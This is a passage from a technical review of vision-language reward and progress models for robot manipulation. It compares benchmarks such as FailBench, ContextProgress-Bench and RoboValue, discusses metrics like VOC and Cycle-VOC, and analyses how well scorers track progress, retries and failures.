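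Robometer's preference output was more accurate at detecting the wrong task than at detecting a worse attempt at the right one. It was correct for 97.6 per cent of pairs that showed different tasks and 82.5 per cent of pairs that differed in quality. GPT-5 mini, which was given only the last frame of each video, scored 65.1 and 55.5 per cent. GPT-5 mini could also answer that neither video was better, so its scores may understate how often it was right when it chose one.

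### What the comparisons add

Removing parts of the training shows how separate the two abilities are. The last column gives the average difference between the final scores of successful and failed attempts.

| Training | VOC | Kendall's τ<sub>a</sub> | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
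| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

VOC hardly changed, while τ<sub>a</sub> doubled. The model trained with progress labels alone put the frames of successful attempts in nearly perfect order, but its final scores for failed attempts were on average only 0.08 lower than for successful ones, close to the difference of 0 that the elapsed-time baseline would have. Its VOC did not reflect how poorly it separated failure from success.

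The middle row is relevant to the doubts about RoboReward's constructed failures. This version was trained without failed attempts, using only comparisons made from other recordings, and it still became much better at ranking real attempts by unfamiliar robots. Removing reversed videos reduced the full model's τ<sub>a</sub> the most, from 0.64 to 0.48. It was 0.56 without the different-task pairs, 0.59 without the suboptimal attempts, and 0.60 without the separate success output.

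Further training on failures is not enough by itself to teach a model to tell success from failure. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned both the original Qwen model and Robometer on about 11,000 recordings from the RoboFAC dataset, which includes failures and corrections. The Qwen model reached a VOC of 0.73 but a τ<sub>a</sub> of only 0.10, and its final scores for successes and failures differed by less than 0.01. Robometer reached a VOC of 0.88 and a τ<sub>a</sub> of 0.80, and its final scores differed by 0.30.

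These figures still provide little information about the middle of a failed attempt. In one published example, Robometer's score fell sharply when the robot dropped a marker, but one example isn't enough to tell how often the score falls after a setback. In another, a coffee-making task, the score tended to stagnate when the instruction was brief but rose steadily when the instruction listed the steps, so the wording can determine whether intermediate work raises the score.

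### Order and separation side by side

In *SRPO*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) test whether the same scorers give rising scores as an attempt progresses and whether they separate successes from failures. Their benchmark has 700 successful and 300 failed attempts from simulators and real robots. They chose successes that progress steadily, without dropped objects or retries, so the test of rising scores includes no setbacks.

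The two measures of order are Spearman's correlation of the score with time and the share of steps on which the score rises. Three others measure how much the scores of successes and failures differ. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) compare the whole distributions, while the standardised mean difference (SMD) divides the gap between the two averages by the typical spread within each group.

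| Scorer | Spearman | Rising steps | MMD | JS | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel differences | 0.125 | 0.498 | 0.274 | 0.548 | 2.1 |
| ImageBind embeddings | 0.957 | 0.837 | 0.356 | 0.408 | 18.1 |
| SRPO | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.615 | 0.572 | 188.8 |

These scorers measure visual distance to successful recordings and use no instruction, so they are not vision-language rewards. The table still shows that a scorer's ranking can depend on the measure used, even among measures of separation. ImageBind, a general model for embedding images and other data, orders frames far better than pixel differences do and does better on two of the three separation measures, but its JS value is lower.

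SRPO's near-perfect results are largely due to how Fei and colleagues calculate the scores. For a successful attempt, they embed increasingly long stretches of the video and measure how close each one is to the embedding of the complete video. Longer stretches resemble the complete video more closely, so a failed attempt's scores would probably rise too if they compared it with its own full video. Instead, they compare failed attempts with typical successes.

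The SMD of 188.8 also seems to result from the scaling. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so an average gap of 189 standard deviations requires a spread of about 0.005 or less in at least some tasks. Each successful video's closest stretch automatically gets a score of 1, so successes can differ little at the end.

### FailBench

FailBench combines 1,176 failed and 1,021 successful attempts from 14 public sources, 12 recorded with real robots and two in simulators. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and people staged the rest or made them by altering recordings. Navasardyan and colleagues kept the original labels but inspected about a quarter of the benchmark and replaced wrong or ambiguous examples.

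The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77 across sources. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, reached 0.75, and GPT-4o reached 0.69. These are not the newest general models, so current systems may score higher. Robometer was not among the thirteen models tested, although the benchmark includes some of its test recordings.

The test may also be easier than judging everything a robot does, because it leaves out some of the hardest cases. From RoboRewardBench, the researchers counted grade 5 as success and grades 2 and 3 as failure, and excluded grade 4 as ambiguous. They also dropped the "suboptimal" and "partial progress" categories from two other sources. Many near-misses and partial completions are therefore missing. FailBench also does not test progress during an attempt.

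Natural failures appear somewhat harder to judge than staged or constructed ones. Averaging the published results by source gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.6 for natural failures and 0.65 for the others. But there are only a few sources of each kind, and they also differ in their tasks, robots and cameras.

### When the outcome depends on contact

Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that how well models judge an outcome depends more on the visual evidence than on the type of robot or task. Models do well when they only need to see which object moved and where, but badly when the outcome depends on whether two things are touching or properly joined, as when a gripper closes on nothing or a peg stops just short of its hole.

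The clearest figures come from recordings of a person guiding the robot on an assembly task board. The thirteen models averaged 0.52 on these, barely above chance, and none exceeded 0.60, while Gemma reached 0.95 on one set of staged failures. The assembly result fits the contact explanation, but the models may also have lacked knowledge of this particular board. The explanation otherwise rests on the researchers' own inspection of errors, mostly Gemma's. They do not present it as a measurement because they had no fixed procedure and did not label every attempt by the evidence it required.

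In three of the errors they describe, Gemma gave credit for an action that looked right but did not have the intended result. In one attempt, grapes seemed to be in the gripper from one camera, and Gemma accepted the attempt even though it also received two other views that showed them still on the table. In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The apple appeared in no later frame, but Gemma's reasoning described it as being in the bowl. Gemma also counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and given it half a turn.

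When the evidence was unclear, Gemma tended to label the attempt a success. More reasoning did not seem to fix this, since its wrong answers came with longer reasoning (1,868 characters on average) than its correct ones (1,464). Gemini 3 Flash also labeled 18 of 30 scripted kitchen failures as successes.

Part of the problem is that the decisive area is often only a few dozen pixels wide. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash select the relevant part of the picture from four frames, without knowing the outcome, and then judge the cropped video. Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but reversed 160 correct ones, and balanced accuracy on the assembly recordings was only 0.59. Cameras may not capture some of the necessary evidence. Four of the sources include force or sound recordings, which none of the models received.

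### Specialists and their base models

Five of the thirteen models were built specifically to judge robot attempts. Navasardyan and colleagues compared each with the general model it was based on, using the same prompt and settings.

| Specialist | Balanced accuracy | Base model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | InternVL3-8B | 0.629 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.619 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.675 |
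| ViFailback 8B | 0.587 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.555 |
| FailSense 3B | 0.503 | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.506 |

No specialist beat its base model. The differences for Guardian and FailSense were negligible, but Guardian's average includes two sources on which its developers had already tested it. On the other eleven sources, Guardian scored 0.596 and its base model scored 0.639. This suggests that specialised training can improve results on familiar data but worsen them on other recordings.

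Training had clearly reduced RoboReward's grading error on RoboRewardBench, but on FailBench's sample from that benchmark, RoboReward and its base model both scored 0.71. The sample has just 100 clips and no grade 4s, so much of RoboReward's advantage may lie in finer distinctions that a yes-or-no test doesn't measure.

Accuracy also depends on the grade required for success. On clips from Robometer's test recordings, RoboReward 8B had a balanced accuracy of only 0.53, even though Liang and colleagues had found a τ<sub>a</sub> of 0.47 on that collection. If only a grade of 5 counts as success, a successful attempt graded 4 and a failed one graded 2 are ranked correctly, but both count as failures.

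RoboReward's errors overlap heavily with those of RoboFAC-7B, which almost always outputs "failure". The size of the overlap implies that RoboReward rejected more than half of the successes in FailBench. Yet it accepted all 30 of the scripted kitchen failures. Lowering the threshold would help it accept more of the successes, but it would still accept the kitchen failures.

Robometer's results suggest that training on broader data and on comparisons between whole attempts can produce a specialist that works on unfamiliar robots, while FailBench shows that five earlier specialists mostly did not. Testing Robometer and its base model on FailBench would allow a direct comparison.

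### Training on small visual differences

A gripper that is a millimetre out of place can look almost right and still miss the object. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model for such cases. It takes two images and a task description and chooses the image that shows more progress.

Some training pairs are two frames from the same successful attempt, with the later frame labelled as better. The frames are only 4 to 16 time steps apart, so the visible change is small. Other pairs match a successful attempt with a failed one that began from the same arrangement of robot and objects. At each time step, the frame from the successful attempt counts as better. The shared starting point keeps the model from relying on irrelevant differences in the scene. Each attempt needs only one label, success or failure.

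These labels are approximate. Once one robot has dropped the cup, the frame from the other attempt shows more progress. But in the first frames the two scenes are almost identical, and a robot that later fails may briefly be ahead. In those cases, the label reflects how the attempt will end rather than how much of the task is done. The test pairs are labeled the same way, so high accuracy on them doesn't quite show that a model measures progress accurately.

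On eight simulated kitchen tasks, the trained model chose the labelled frame in 93.6 per cent of pairs. Gemini 3 did so in 54.7 per cent, close to chance, and ROVER, which splits a task into subtasks, did so in 72.1 per cent. On recordings of eight tasks from another dataset, the trained model reached 90.0 per cent.

A version trained only on successes still scored 88.6 per cent on the kitchen tasks overall, but Sudhakar and colleagues report a 26 per cent drop on pairs that compared a success with a failure. The overall figure reflects little of this loss, presumably because such pairs were a minority of the test. As with Robometer, the model did not learn to recognise failure from the order of successful frames.

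The earlier methods averaged 73 per cent accuracy when the frames were more than about seven seconds apart, but only 56 per cent when they were one to five seconds apart. The trained model's accuracy fell by just 2 per cent at the shorter intervals. It averaged 74.0 per cent on six tasks absent from its training, so part of its skill carried over to new tasks, but much of it depended on having seen how a robot fails at the same task.

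The researchers also used the model to choose a real robot's actions. A video generator predicted the result of five possible actions, and the model picked the most promising one. The robot picked up a Lego block in 16 of 50 trials, compared with 11 without this help and 12 with the version trained only on successes. The model did best, as expected, but with 50 trials each, a difference of four or five could easily be chance.

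## Progress when scenes look alike or the robot retries

Two common situations make the middle of a task especially hard to score.

The same scene can occur at different stages of a task. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf and bring it back to the table, three times. When the cup is on the table, true progress may be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and a picture of the table doesn't show which.

Time can also pass without progress. Suppose the robot takes 20 seconds to put the cup on the shelf, but spends seconds 4 to 14 closing its gripper on nothing, backing off and trying again. The *t*/*T* label rises from 0.2 to 0.7 in those ten seconds, although the cup hasn't moved.

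### What a single image leaves out

*ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) calls progress context-dependent when the instruction and the current image are not enough to determine it. The missing context is a particular fact about what happened earlier, such as the number of completed round trips. A recording of the whole attempt contains this fact, but the model still has to infer it, and which fact matters depends on the task and the moment.

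Their benchmark, ContextProgress-Bench, covers three settings:

- *State recall*: the decisive fact was visible earlier but has left the picture. A robot carrying a block back to its original mat is an example, because the picture no longer shows which mat that was.
- *Sequence tracking*: the steps have a fixed order, and the picture shows the current step but not whether the robot completed the earlier ones.
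- *Recurrence disambiguation*: an event repeats and looks almost the same each time, as when a robot presses a button eight times.

The benchmark has 120 episodes of 24 tasks. The researchers divided the episodes by hand into 552 steps and wrote down the context each step requires.

For a scorer that receives only the instruction and the current image, they also prove a minimum error that no training can remove. If two identical scenes have progress *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the scorer must give both the same score *v*, and

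$$\lvert v-p_1\rvert+\lvert v-p_2\rvert\;\ge\;\lvert p_1-p_2\rvert$$

The average error on the two scenes is therefore at least half the difference in progress. If the cup stands on the table equally often at each of its four stages, any score from 1/3 to 2/3 minimizes the average error, which is then 1/3.

This limit applies to the basic image-text similarity reward, which compares one image with one sentence. Each time the cup returns to the table, the reward returns to its starting value, so it can't show that the robot has completed another round trip. A larger CLIP model or better training on frame order can't help, because the input lacks that information. However, Zhang and colleagues note in their earlier survey that single images make a scorer fast and easy to use while the robot is working, whereas a longer history gives better evidence but is harder to process in time.

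Adding frames helps only if they include the decisive moment. A scorer that draws eight frames at random from the attempt so far has an 85 per cent chance of missing an event that takes up 2 per cent of that time (0.98<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.85).

### Supplying the missing context

Zhang and colleagues ran five progress models on the benchmark twice. In the first run, each model received the whole episode and its instruction. In the second, it scored one step at a time, with an instruction that included the correct context, such as which block to move and where it came from. The researchers set the boundaries between steps themselves. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 100.

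| Model | Without context | With context, true starting point | With context, model's own starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine 3B | 15.6 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| ProgressLM | 18.0 | 4.2 | 16.7 |
| VLAC | 24.4 | 4.5 | 17.1 |
| Robometer | 25.4 | 4.9 | 11.4 |
| TOPReward | 31.0 | 6.7 | 9.4 |

Giving the models the correct context and starting point reduced the error by 77 to 82 per cent. Without this information, they made predictable mistakes. In one episode, the score was already 78 per cent when the robot had inserted only the first of three tubes. In another, the score stayed about the same while the robot pressed a button eight times.

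Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can estimate progress but lack the right context. Their results are weaker evidence for the first claim than they appear. The episodes have 4.6 steps on average, so a step covers about 22 points of the scale. If progress rises evenly within each step, a scorer that ignored the images and always gave the middle of the current step would be wrong by about 5.4 points on average. TOPReward did worse than this, and the other four did only slightly better. A scorer could therefore get most of the improvement from the correct step and its position alone.

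The last column is a harder test because each step starts from the model's final score on the previous step. The improvement in that column ranges from 7 to 70 per cent. The videos in the second run were also shorter, which may itself have helped, since the ROVER study found that models describe long series of frames less reliably.

The researchers built ProgressCompass to find the context automatically. A general vision-language model lists the steps and describes the next one, including the visible change it should produce. Robometer, without further training, scores only the frames since that step began. When its score suggests that the step is complete, another general model compares frames from the start, middle and end of the step with the expected change, then accepts or rejects the step as complete. A text-only model keeps the record of accepted steps.

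This reduced Robometer's error from 25.4 to 9.3. Much of the gain came from checking against the expected change. When the checking model was not given a description of that change, the error rose to 17.5, and the number of episodes stuck on an unconfirmed step rose from 7 to 40.

ProgressCompass also scored partly completed tasks more accurately. In one test, the researchers cut videos short but kept the full instruction, so the correct score was the progress made up to the cut. ProgressCompass was off by 7.3 points on average, Robometer by 32.7 and TOPReward by 50.3. TOPReward's error is partly due to its rescaling, which makes almost every video reach 100 at some point. The evidence is also thin, because this test and two others used only 15 altered examples in total.

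### Scores around a retry

ContextProgress-Bench mainly tests whether a scorer can place a step within a task. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how scores change when a step goes wrong in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*. They recorded people controlling a real robot to pick up a spoon, stack blocks, fold a towel and open a drawer, and marked each retry, the moment when the operator began to correct a mistake. They then counted how often the score at the retry was lower than before the mistake, and how often it was lower than after the recovery. They measured VOC separately, on successful recordings without mistakes.

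The first row of the table follows from the definition of the elapsed-time baseline. The others are their results.

| Scorer | VOC | Higher before the mistake | Higher after the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed-time baseline | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 0.086 | 0.828 |
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 0.296 | 0.854 |
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 0.329 | 0.917 |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 0.740 | 0.967 |

Around a retry, Robometer behaved much like the elapsed-time baseline. Its training included partly reversed videos with falling progress labels, but it evidently didn't learn from them to recognise small mistakes such as a poor grip or a misaligned block.

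Qin and colleagues propose ReTVL, which uses *t*/*T* labels away from retries. Near a retry, it uses only comparisons, which train the model to score the moment of correction lower than the moments shortly before and after it. An annotator marks one moment per retry and doesn't have to decide how much progress the robot lost. ReTVL had an advantage over Robometer and TOPReward, which are general-purpose scorers, because it trained on 30 annotated recordings of each test task. RECAP-Value, a progress model the researchers implemented without retry comparisons, is a closer match. Its VOC was almost the same as ReTVL's, but it gave the higher score to the moment before the mistake less than half as often.

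Whether the score should fall at every retry is debatable. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counts a failed grasp as lost progress only if the robot was already holding the object. A robot that closes its gripper beside the cup neither gains nor loses progress. By this definition, a flat score during the miss would be correct, even though it would fail Qin and colleagues' comparison. A score that keeps rising would still be wrong.

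Nie and colleagues therefore distinguish stalled progress from lost progress. Their annotators mark where progress stops, falls or recovers, and the model learns from comparisons between these moments and from *t*/*T* labels on attempts without such events. Annotators can still disagree even with a careful definition. GPT-5.6 Sol and a human annotator, working independently, chose the same main category for 88 per cent of 8,146 RoboArena attempts.

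In a simulated test on losses from which the robot never recovered, a model trained only on time labels ranked the two moments correctly in 42 per cent of comparisons, and one trained on both time labels and comparisons did so in 54 per cent. A model trained only on comparisons did best, at 59 per cent, but its scores varied by just 0.002 within a video on average. Comparisons show which moment should score lower but not by how much, so time labels are still useful for setting the scale.

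### Reference curves for hesitation and error

Measuring how wrong a score is requires a reference curve that doesn't simply rise with time. *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) introduced Suboptimal-Value-Bench, which has 800 imperfect attempts by several types of robot. People label the frames in which the robot hesitates or retries, and the benchmark converts these labels into reference curves of progress.

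The researchers used the benchmark to test their World Value Model, which they built on a model trained to predict video. They argue that ordinary vision-language models represent time poorly because they learn mostly from still or widely spaced images. To teach the model that progress can stop or reverse, they kept, repeated or reversed frames of demonstrations. Altered demonstrations like these lack real failures, so the benchmark's imperfect attempts are a useful test.

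Wang and colleagues report the best results so far on both expert and imperfect recordings. During hesitations, their model's root-mean-square error was 0.07 on recordings from AgileX robots, 0.05 on ARX robots and 0.04 in the RoboSuite simulator. On retries, its VOC was 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75, respectively, compared with 0.94 on expert trajectories from Open X-Embodiment. Retries appear harder than expert trajectories, although this comparison uses different recordings.

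The hesitation errors are hard to interpret without knowing how long the hesitations lasted. Suppose the reference curve stays flat for a tenth of the video, while a score starts at the right value but rises with elapsed time. The score's error grows from 0 to 0.1, so its root-mean-square error over the hesitation is 0.1/√3, or about 0.06. A small error is therefore strong evidence against the elapsed-time explanation only if the hesitation is long.

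*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, from October 2026, gives a formula for such a curve. It accompanies ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 real-robot episodes in which a robot turns over parcels or scans and stores medicine bottles. All the episodes succeed, but 263 include mistakes such as empty grasps and dropped objects. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames where errors occurred.

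Within a stage, the target rises evenly. During an error that lasts *L* frames, it falls by β per frame:

$$\beta=\min\left(\alpha,\frac{v}{L}\right)$$

Here α is the rate at which the target was rising before the error, and *v* is its value when the error began. After the error, the target rises fast enough to reach its normal value at the end of the stage.

For example, suppose a stage runs from 0.2 to 0.6 over 40 frames, so α is 0.01. If an error begins at frame 20 and lasts ten frames, the target falls from 0.4 to 0.3. It then has to rise by 0.03 per frame to reach 0.6 by frame 40.

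How far the target falls depends on how long the error lasts, not on how much work the robot loses. In this example, a bottle that slips out of the gripper in two frames lowers the target by 0.02, while an empty grasp that takes 20 frames but loses no work would lower it by 0.2. The labels show when progress falls but only roughly how far, so even a model that matched them perfectly wouldn't measure task progress exactly.

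The researchers trained their own estimator, REMORA, and an earlier stage-based model, SARM, on the same targets.

| Task | Test episodes with mistakes | REMORA error | SARM error | REMORA rank correlation | SARM rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 1 of 196 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.999 | 0.988 |
| Bottles | 25 of 120 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.959 | 0.978 |

Prediction errors are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rank correlation is with the target, not with time. REMORA is clearly more accurate on the parcels, where the test includes almost no mistakes. On the bottles, the two models' prediction errors are nearly equal and SARM ranks the frames better. REMORA's curves are much smoother on both tasks. Only about 3 per cent of the labelled bottle frames show mistakes, so these averages are a poor measure of how well either model follows a setback. Separate results for the intervals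 with mistakes would be more informative.

The experiments give better evidence for two features of REMORA's design, one of which is a memory that the model updates with each new frame. On the parcels, other versions received four sets of camera images instead. Their error was 0.015 when the images went back a tenth of a second, 0.012 for one second and 0.011 for three seconds. A longer history reduced the error, and the memory reduced it slightly further.

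REMORA's other feature handles pictures that could belong to more than one stage. If a picture could show progress of either 0.2 or 0.7, averaging the two gives 0.45, which fits neither stage. REMORA instead predicts a probability for each of 201 levels of progress and selects the peak closest to its previous estimate. When the researchers used the median instead, the error on the bottles rose from 0.033 to 0.060. But selecting the closest peak favours continuity, which could delay the response to a sudden drop in progress.

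### Scoring by the actions that remain

*ProcVLM*, from May 2026, describes a model that lists the remaining actions in words before estimating progress. For the cup, it might list "grasp the cup, carry it to the shelf, release it". If the cup falls, the model can add grasping back to the list and lower the score, even though more time has passed.

The training labels come from lists of subtasks, which a larger vision-language model produces by watching the complete video. Each subtask gets a share of total progress in proportion to a weight:

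$$w_k=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{K\,d_k}{T},\;0.75,\;1.25\right)$$

*K* is the number of subtasks, *d<sub>k</sub>* is the duration of subtask *k*, and *T* is the length of the video. "Clip" raises values below 0.75 to 0.75 and lowers values above 1.25 to 1.25, so that a subtask doesn't count for much more just because it took a long time.

Suppose that in the 20-second attempt with the cup, reaching takes 4 seconds, grasping 10, carrying 4 and releasing 2. The weights are 0.8, 1.25, 0.8 and 0.75. Grasping gets 1.25/3.6, or 35 per cent of the total, while a time label would give it 50 per cent.

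Within a subtask, the label rises with the amount of visible change between neighbouring frames, so it barely rises when the robot stands still. But a robot that keeps missing the cup produces plenty of visible change, and the formula counts change in any direction as progress. The training labels can never fall. They give less credit for a long retry than time labels do, but they still give some.

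On simulated tasks absent from its training, ProcVLM reached a VOC of 0.728 when given short, shuffled groups of frames, compared with 0.716 for Robo-Dopamine and 0.530 for Robometer. Robo-Dopamine's result may be too low because a blank image replaced one of its usual inputs.

Another experiment separates the effect of naming the remaining actions from the effect of the large training set. The researchers gave four versions one successful demonstration of each RoboFAC task and tested them on successes and failures. The table includes the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures success detection and is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for chance. The last column shows the error in locating the point of failure.

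| Trained on subtask data | Names remaining actions | VOC on successes | Matthews coefficient | Failure location error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.914 | 0.792 | 0.124 |
| Yes | No | 0.904 | 0.760 | 0.128 |
| No | Yes | 0.828 | 0.595 | 0.234 |
| No | No | 0.880 | 0.685 | 0.199 |

Most of the benefit came from the training data. Naming the remaining actions helped a little after that training but made all three results worse without it. This may be because the untrained model wrote poor lists of those actions, which made its scores less accurate, but the experiment didn't measure the lists' quality.

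A wrong list of steps can make the score too high or too low. Suppose the robot has to put the cup in a cabinet and close the door. If the list omits closing the door, the score can reach 1 while the door is still open. If the list includes an unnecessary step, such as turning the cup's handle to the front, a finished task can stay below 1. If a failed grasp counts as complete on the list, carrying becomes the next step, and the score rises while the gripper is empty.

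Errors in the training lists are harder to notice. If the annotating model records a retry as a new subtask, the second grasp gets its own share of progress, about a quarter when there are four subtasks of similar length. The reward model then learns to reward the robot for having to try again. The researchers acknowledge that poor subtask lists and boundaries can affect the scores, and they refined the reward model on about 15,000 recordings they had selected by hand for accurate subtasks.

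Human judges accepted 84 per cent of ProcVLM's plans for the next steps in the unfamiliar simulated tasks, compared with 59 per cent of GPT-5.4's. A wrong plan need not produce a wrong progress score, because ProcVLM estimates progress from the images as well as the text. But unlike ProgressCompass, ProcVLM has no separate model that checks whether a step has produced the expected change.

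## RoboValue and videos in which progress reverses

Most of the results so far come from tests that a scorer's own developers designed, each on different recordings. In autumn 2026, Liu and colleagues ran many of the same scorers on one benchmark, RoboValue. It covers 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 simulated and 20 real, with 2,792 test trajectories. Operators with virtual-reality controllers recorded smooth successes, staged mistakes with and without recovery, tasks with repeated actions, and the same task done in different valid orders.

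Liu and colleagues tested seventeen scorers without task-specific help and seven others with one demonstration of each task. Some of the seven are versions of models in the first group. They multiply every score by 100 and give simulated and real tasks equal weight. They also ran three simple references: random scores, a constant score of 0.5, and the elapsed-time baseline.

### Playing a success forwards and backwards

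Cycle-VOC separates progress from elapsed time as follows:

1. The scorer rates a successful recording in its normal order.
2. At the last frame the video turns round and plays back to the start, as one continuous sequence. A scorer that uses earlier frames still has the forward half in its input.
3. Spearman's correlation measures whether the scores rise in the forward half.
4. A second correlation measures whether they fall in the reverse half. The turning point belongs to both halves, and a half with constant scores gets 0.
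5. Cycle-VOC is the average of the two correlations:

$$\text{Cycle-VOC}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\rho_{\text{forward}}+\rho_{\text{reverse}}\right)$$

The successful six-frame run with the cup becomes an 11-frame video. The perfect tracker's score rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0, so its correlation is 1 in each half and 1 on average. The elapsed-time baseline keeps rising, so it gets 1 for the forward half, −1 for the reverse half and 0 overall. The end-state detector outputs 1 only at the turning point and gets 0.65 in each half and 0.65 overall, the same as its ordinary VOC. Cycle-VOC therefore exposes a score that follows time, but it is no better than VOC at exposing one that responds only to the finished task.

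Cycle-VOC also adds nothing to VOC for a scorer that rates each image separately, because a frame gets the same score whether the video runs forward or backward. LIV, the image-text model trained on kitchen videos, scores 8.3 on both.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same idea earlier, in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, to test VLAC, a model that compares two images and outputs how much closer the second is to the goal, with a negative number for a step backwards. They reversed entire recordings and measured whether the scores fell, using a metric they call VROC. On Bridge recordings, VLAC's larger version had a VOC of 0.97 and a VROC of 0.99. A version trained without one collection of human videos had a VOC of 0.58 on recordings of human hands but a VROC of −0.41, so its scores tended to rise whether the video ran forwards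 or backwards.

Zhai and colleagues combined the two figures with a harmonic mean:

$$\text{VOC-F1}=\frac{2\cdot\text{VOC}\cdot\text{VROC}}{\text{VOC}+\text{VROC}}$$

The harmonic mean works when both values are positive. For 0.58 and −0.41, it gives −2.8, which is lower than either value. For the elapsed-time baseline, whose values are 1 and −1, it requires dividing by zero. Cycle-VOC uses the plain average, which has neither problem.

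The two tests also differ in what comes before the reversal. A video reversed from its first frame contains no completed task that is later undone, whereas Cycle-VOC shows the scorer the whole success first. This matters for VLAC, which adds up its comparisons by the rule

$$v_{\text{new}}=v+c\,(1-v)$$

where *c* is the latest comparison. If *v* is 0.75 and *c* is −0.5, the score falls only to 0.625. If *v* has reached 1, no comparison can lower it. On RoboValue, VLAC's larger version had a VOC of only 28.5 and a Cycle-VOC of 26.1 without a demonstration, and 74.3 and 63.4 with one. Its near-perfect results on Bridge, which was part of its training data, did not carry over.

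### Rising scores and recurring scenes

The next table adds success-failure separation and Memory-VOC. Memory-VOC is ordinary VOC on eight tasks in which similar scenes recur, such as pressing a button five times or opening and closing three drawers.

| Scorer | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC | Success-failure separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 52.3 |
| Elapsed-time baseline | 100 | 0 | 100 | 51.3 |
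| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.5 | 96.2 | 89.8 | 90.4 |
| Flora | 94.2 | 83.4 | 90.5 | 90.0 |
| TOPReward-32B | 93.6 | 25.3 | 90.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.3 | 88.5 | 52.2 | 88.6 |
| Robometer | 86.1 | 89.4 | 2.4 | 81.3 |
| RoboReward 8B | 83.4 | 43.0 | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| LIV | 8.3 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 54.4 |

Flora is a 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on graded outcomes, judgements of action quality and checklists of task steps. The baseline's separation score of 51.3 looks odd, since the baseline should give every video the same final score. Presumably the average over the last 2 per cent of a video differs slightly between recordings, and these differences determine at random which video in each pair scores higher.

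TOPReward, which uses the probability of the word "True" as its score, comes closest to the elapsed-time baseline. Its VOC (93.6) is higher than Robometer's, but its Cycle-VOC (25.3) is far lower. Cycle-VOC averages the forward and reverse halves, and the forward half is the ordinary VOC, so the reverse half must be about −43 (2 × 25.3 − 93.6). The score therefore tended to keep rising while the robot's progress reversed.

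TOPReward's wording may be part of the reason. The model judges a statement that the video shows a robot completing the task. After the turning point, the video has already shown the task being completed, so "True" is a defensible answer even when the final frame shows an untouched scene. But this would better explain a score that stays high than one that keeps rising.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. TOPReward-32B had a VOC above 90 on 12 of the 13 simulated tasks, but its Cycle-VOC on the same tasks ranged from 89 for a stacking toy to −8 for putting away a laptop and headphones. Its overall Cycle-VOC was 54.4 with a different robot, about twice the standard figure. The model can detect reversals in some recordings, but its VOC doesn't indicate which ones.

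Robometer has the opposite weakness. It tracks reversed video slightly better than ordinary video, but when similar scenes recur, its scores are almost unrelated to the order of the work. It receives eight evenly spaced frames from the attempt so far. A robot that presses a button five times moves between waiting and pressing at least ten times, more than eight frames can show. RynnValue, a model that predicts the time left until completion, also receives eight frames, and its 4-billion-parameter version had a Memory-VOC of −23.9. Flora receives up to 64 frames.

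A high Memory-VOC is weak evidence of memory by itself, because the elapsed-time baseline scores 100. TOPReward scores 90.7 on Memory-VOC but only 25.3 on Cycle-VOC, so its high Memory-VOC doesn't show much. GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora did well on both tests, which elapsed time alone cannot explain.

Liu and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol a helpful prompt, telling it to keep credit for completed work and to lower the estimate if that work was undone. This almost describes the two tests. But Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored only 55.6 and 52.2 on Memory-VOC with the same prompt, so its wording does not explain all of GPT-6.1 Sol's result.

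LIV is the only image-text similarity reward in the comparison. It scored 54.4 for separation and 8.3 for order, while random scores would get about 50 and about 0. On these recordings, LIV barely recognised success or tracked progress. The average again combines very different tasks. In simulation, LIV's separation ranged from 28 for the stacking toy to 93 for filling a pen holder.

Liu and colleagues also compared how much the same piece of work raises the score when the robot does it earlier or later. In one task, the robot sets out a tea set in any order, provided the teapot comes before its lid. A preview version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 gave the robot much more credit for placing the cup last than for placing it first, but a measure of task progress should give about the same credit in either position. The benchmark's consistency score is a poor guide to this problem, because the elapsed-time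 baseline scores 75.5, higher than the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at 67.4.

### Is a reversed video a fair test?

Reversed recordings can show events that never happen. In one simulated task, a robot sweeps blocks into a dustpan. In the reversed video, the blocks slide out of the pan and follow the broom across the table.

Liu and colleagues accept this. They call reverse playback a controlled visual diagnostic that need not show a movement a robot could carry out. Its advantage is that the frames are the same and their order of progress is known, so nobody has to judge how much progress a mistake undid. The playing time still increases while the video runs in reverse.

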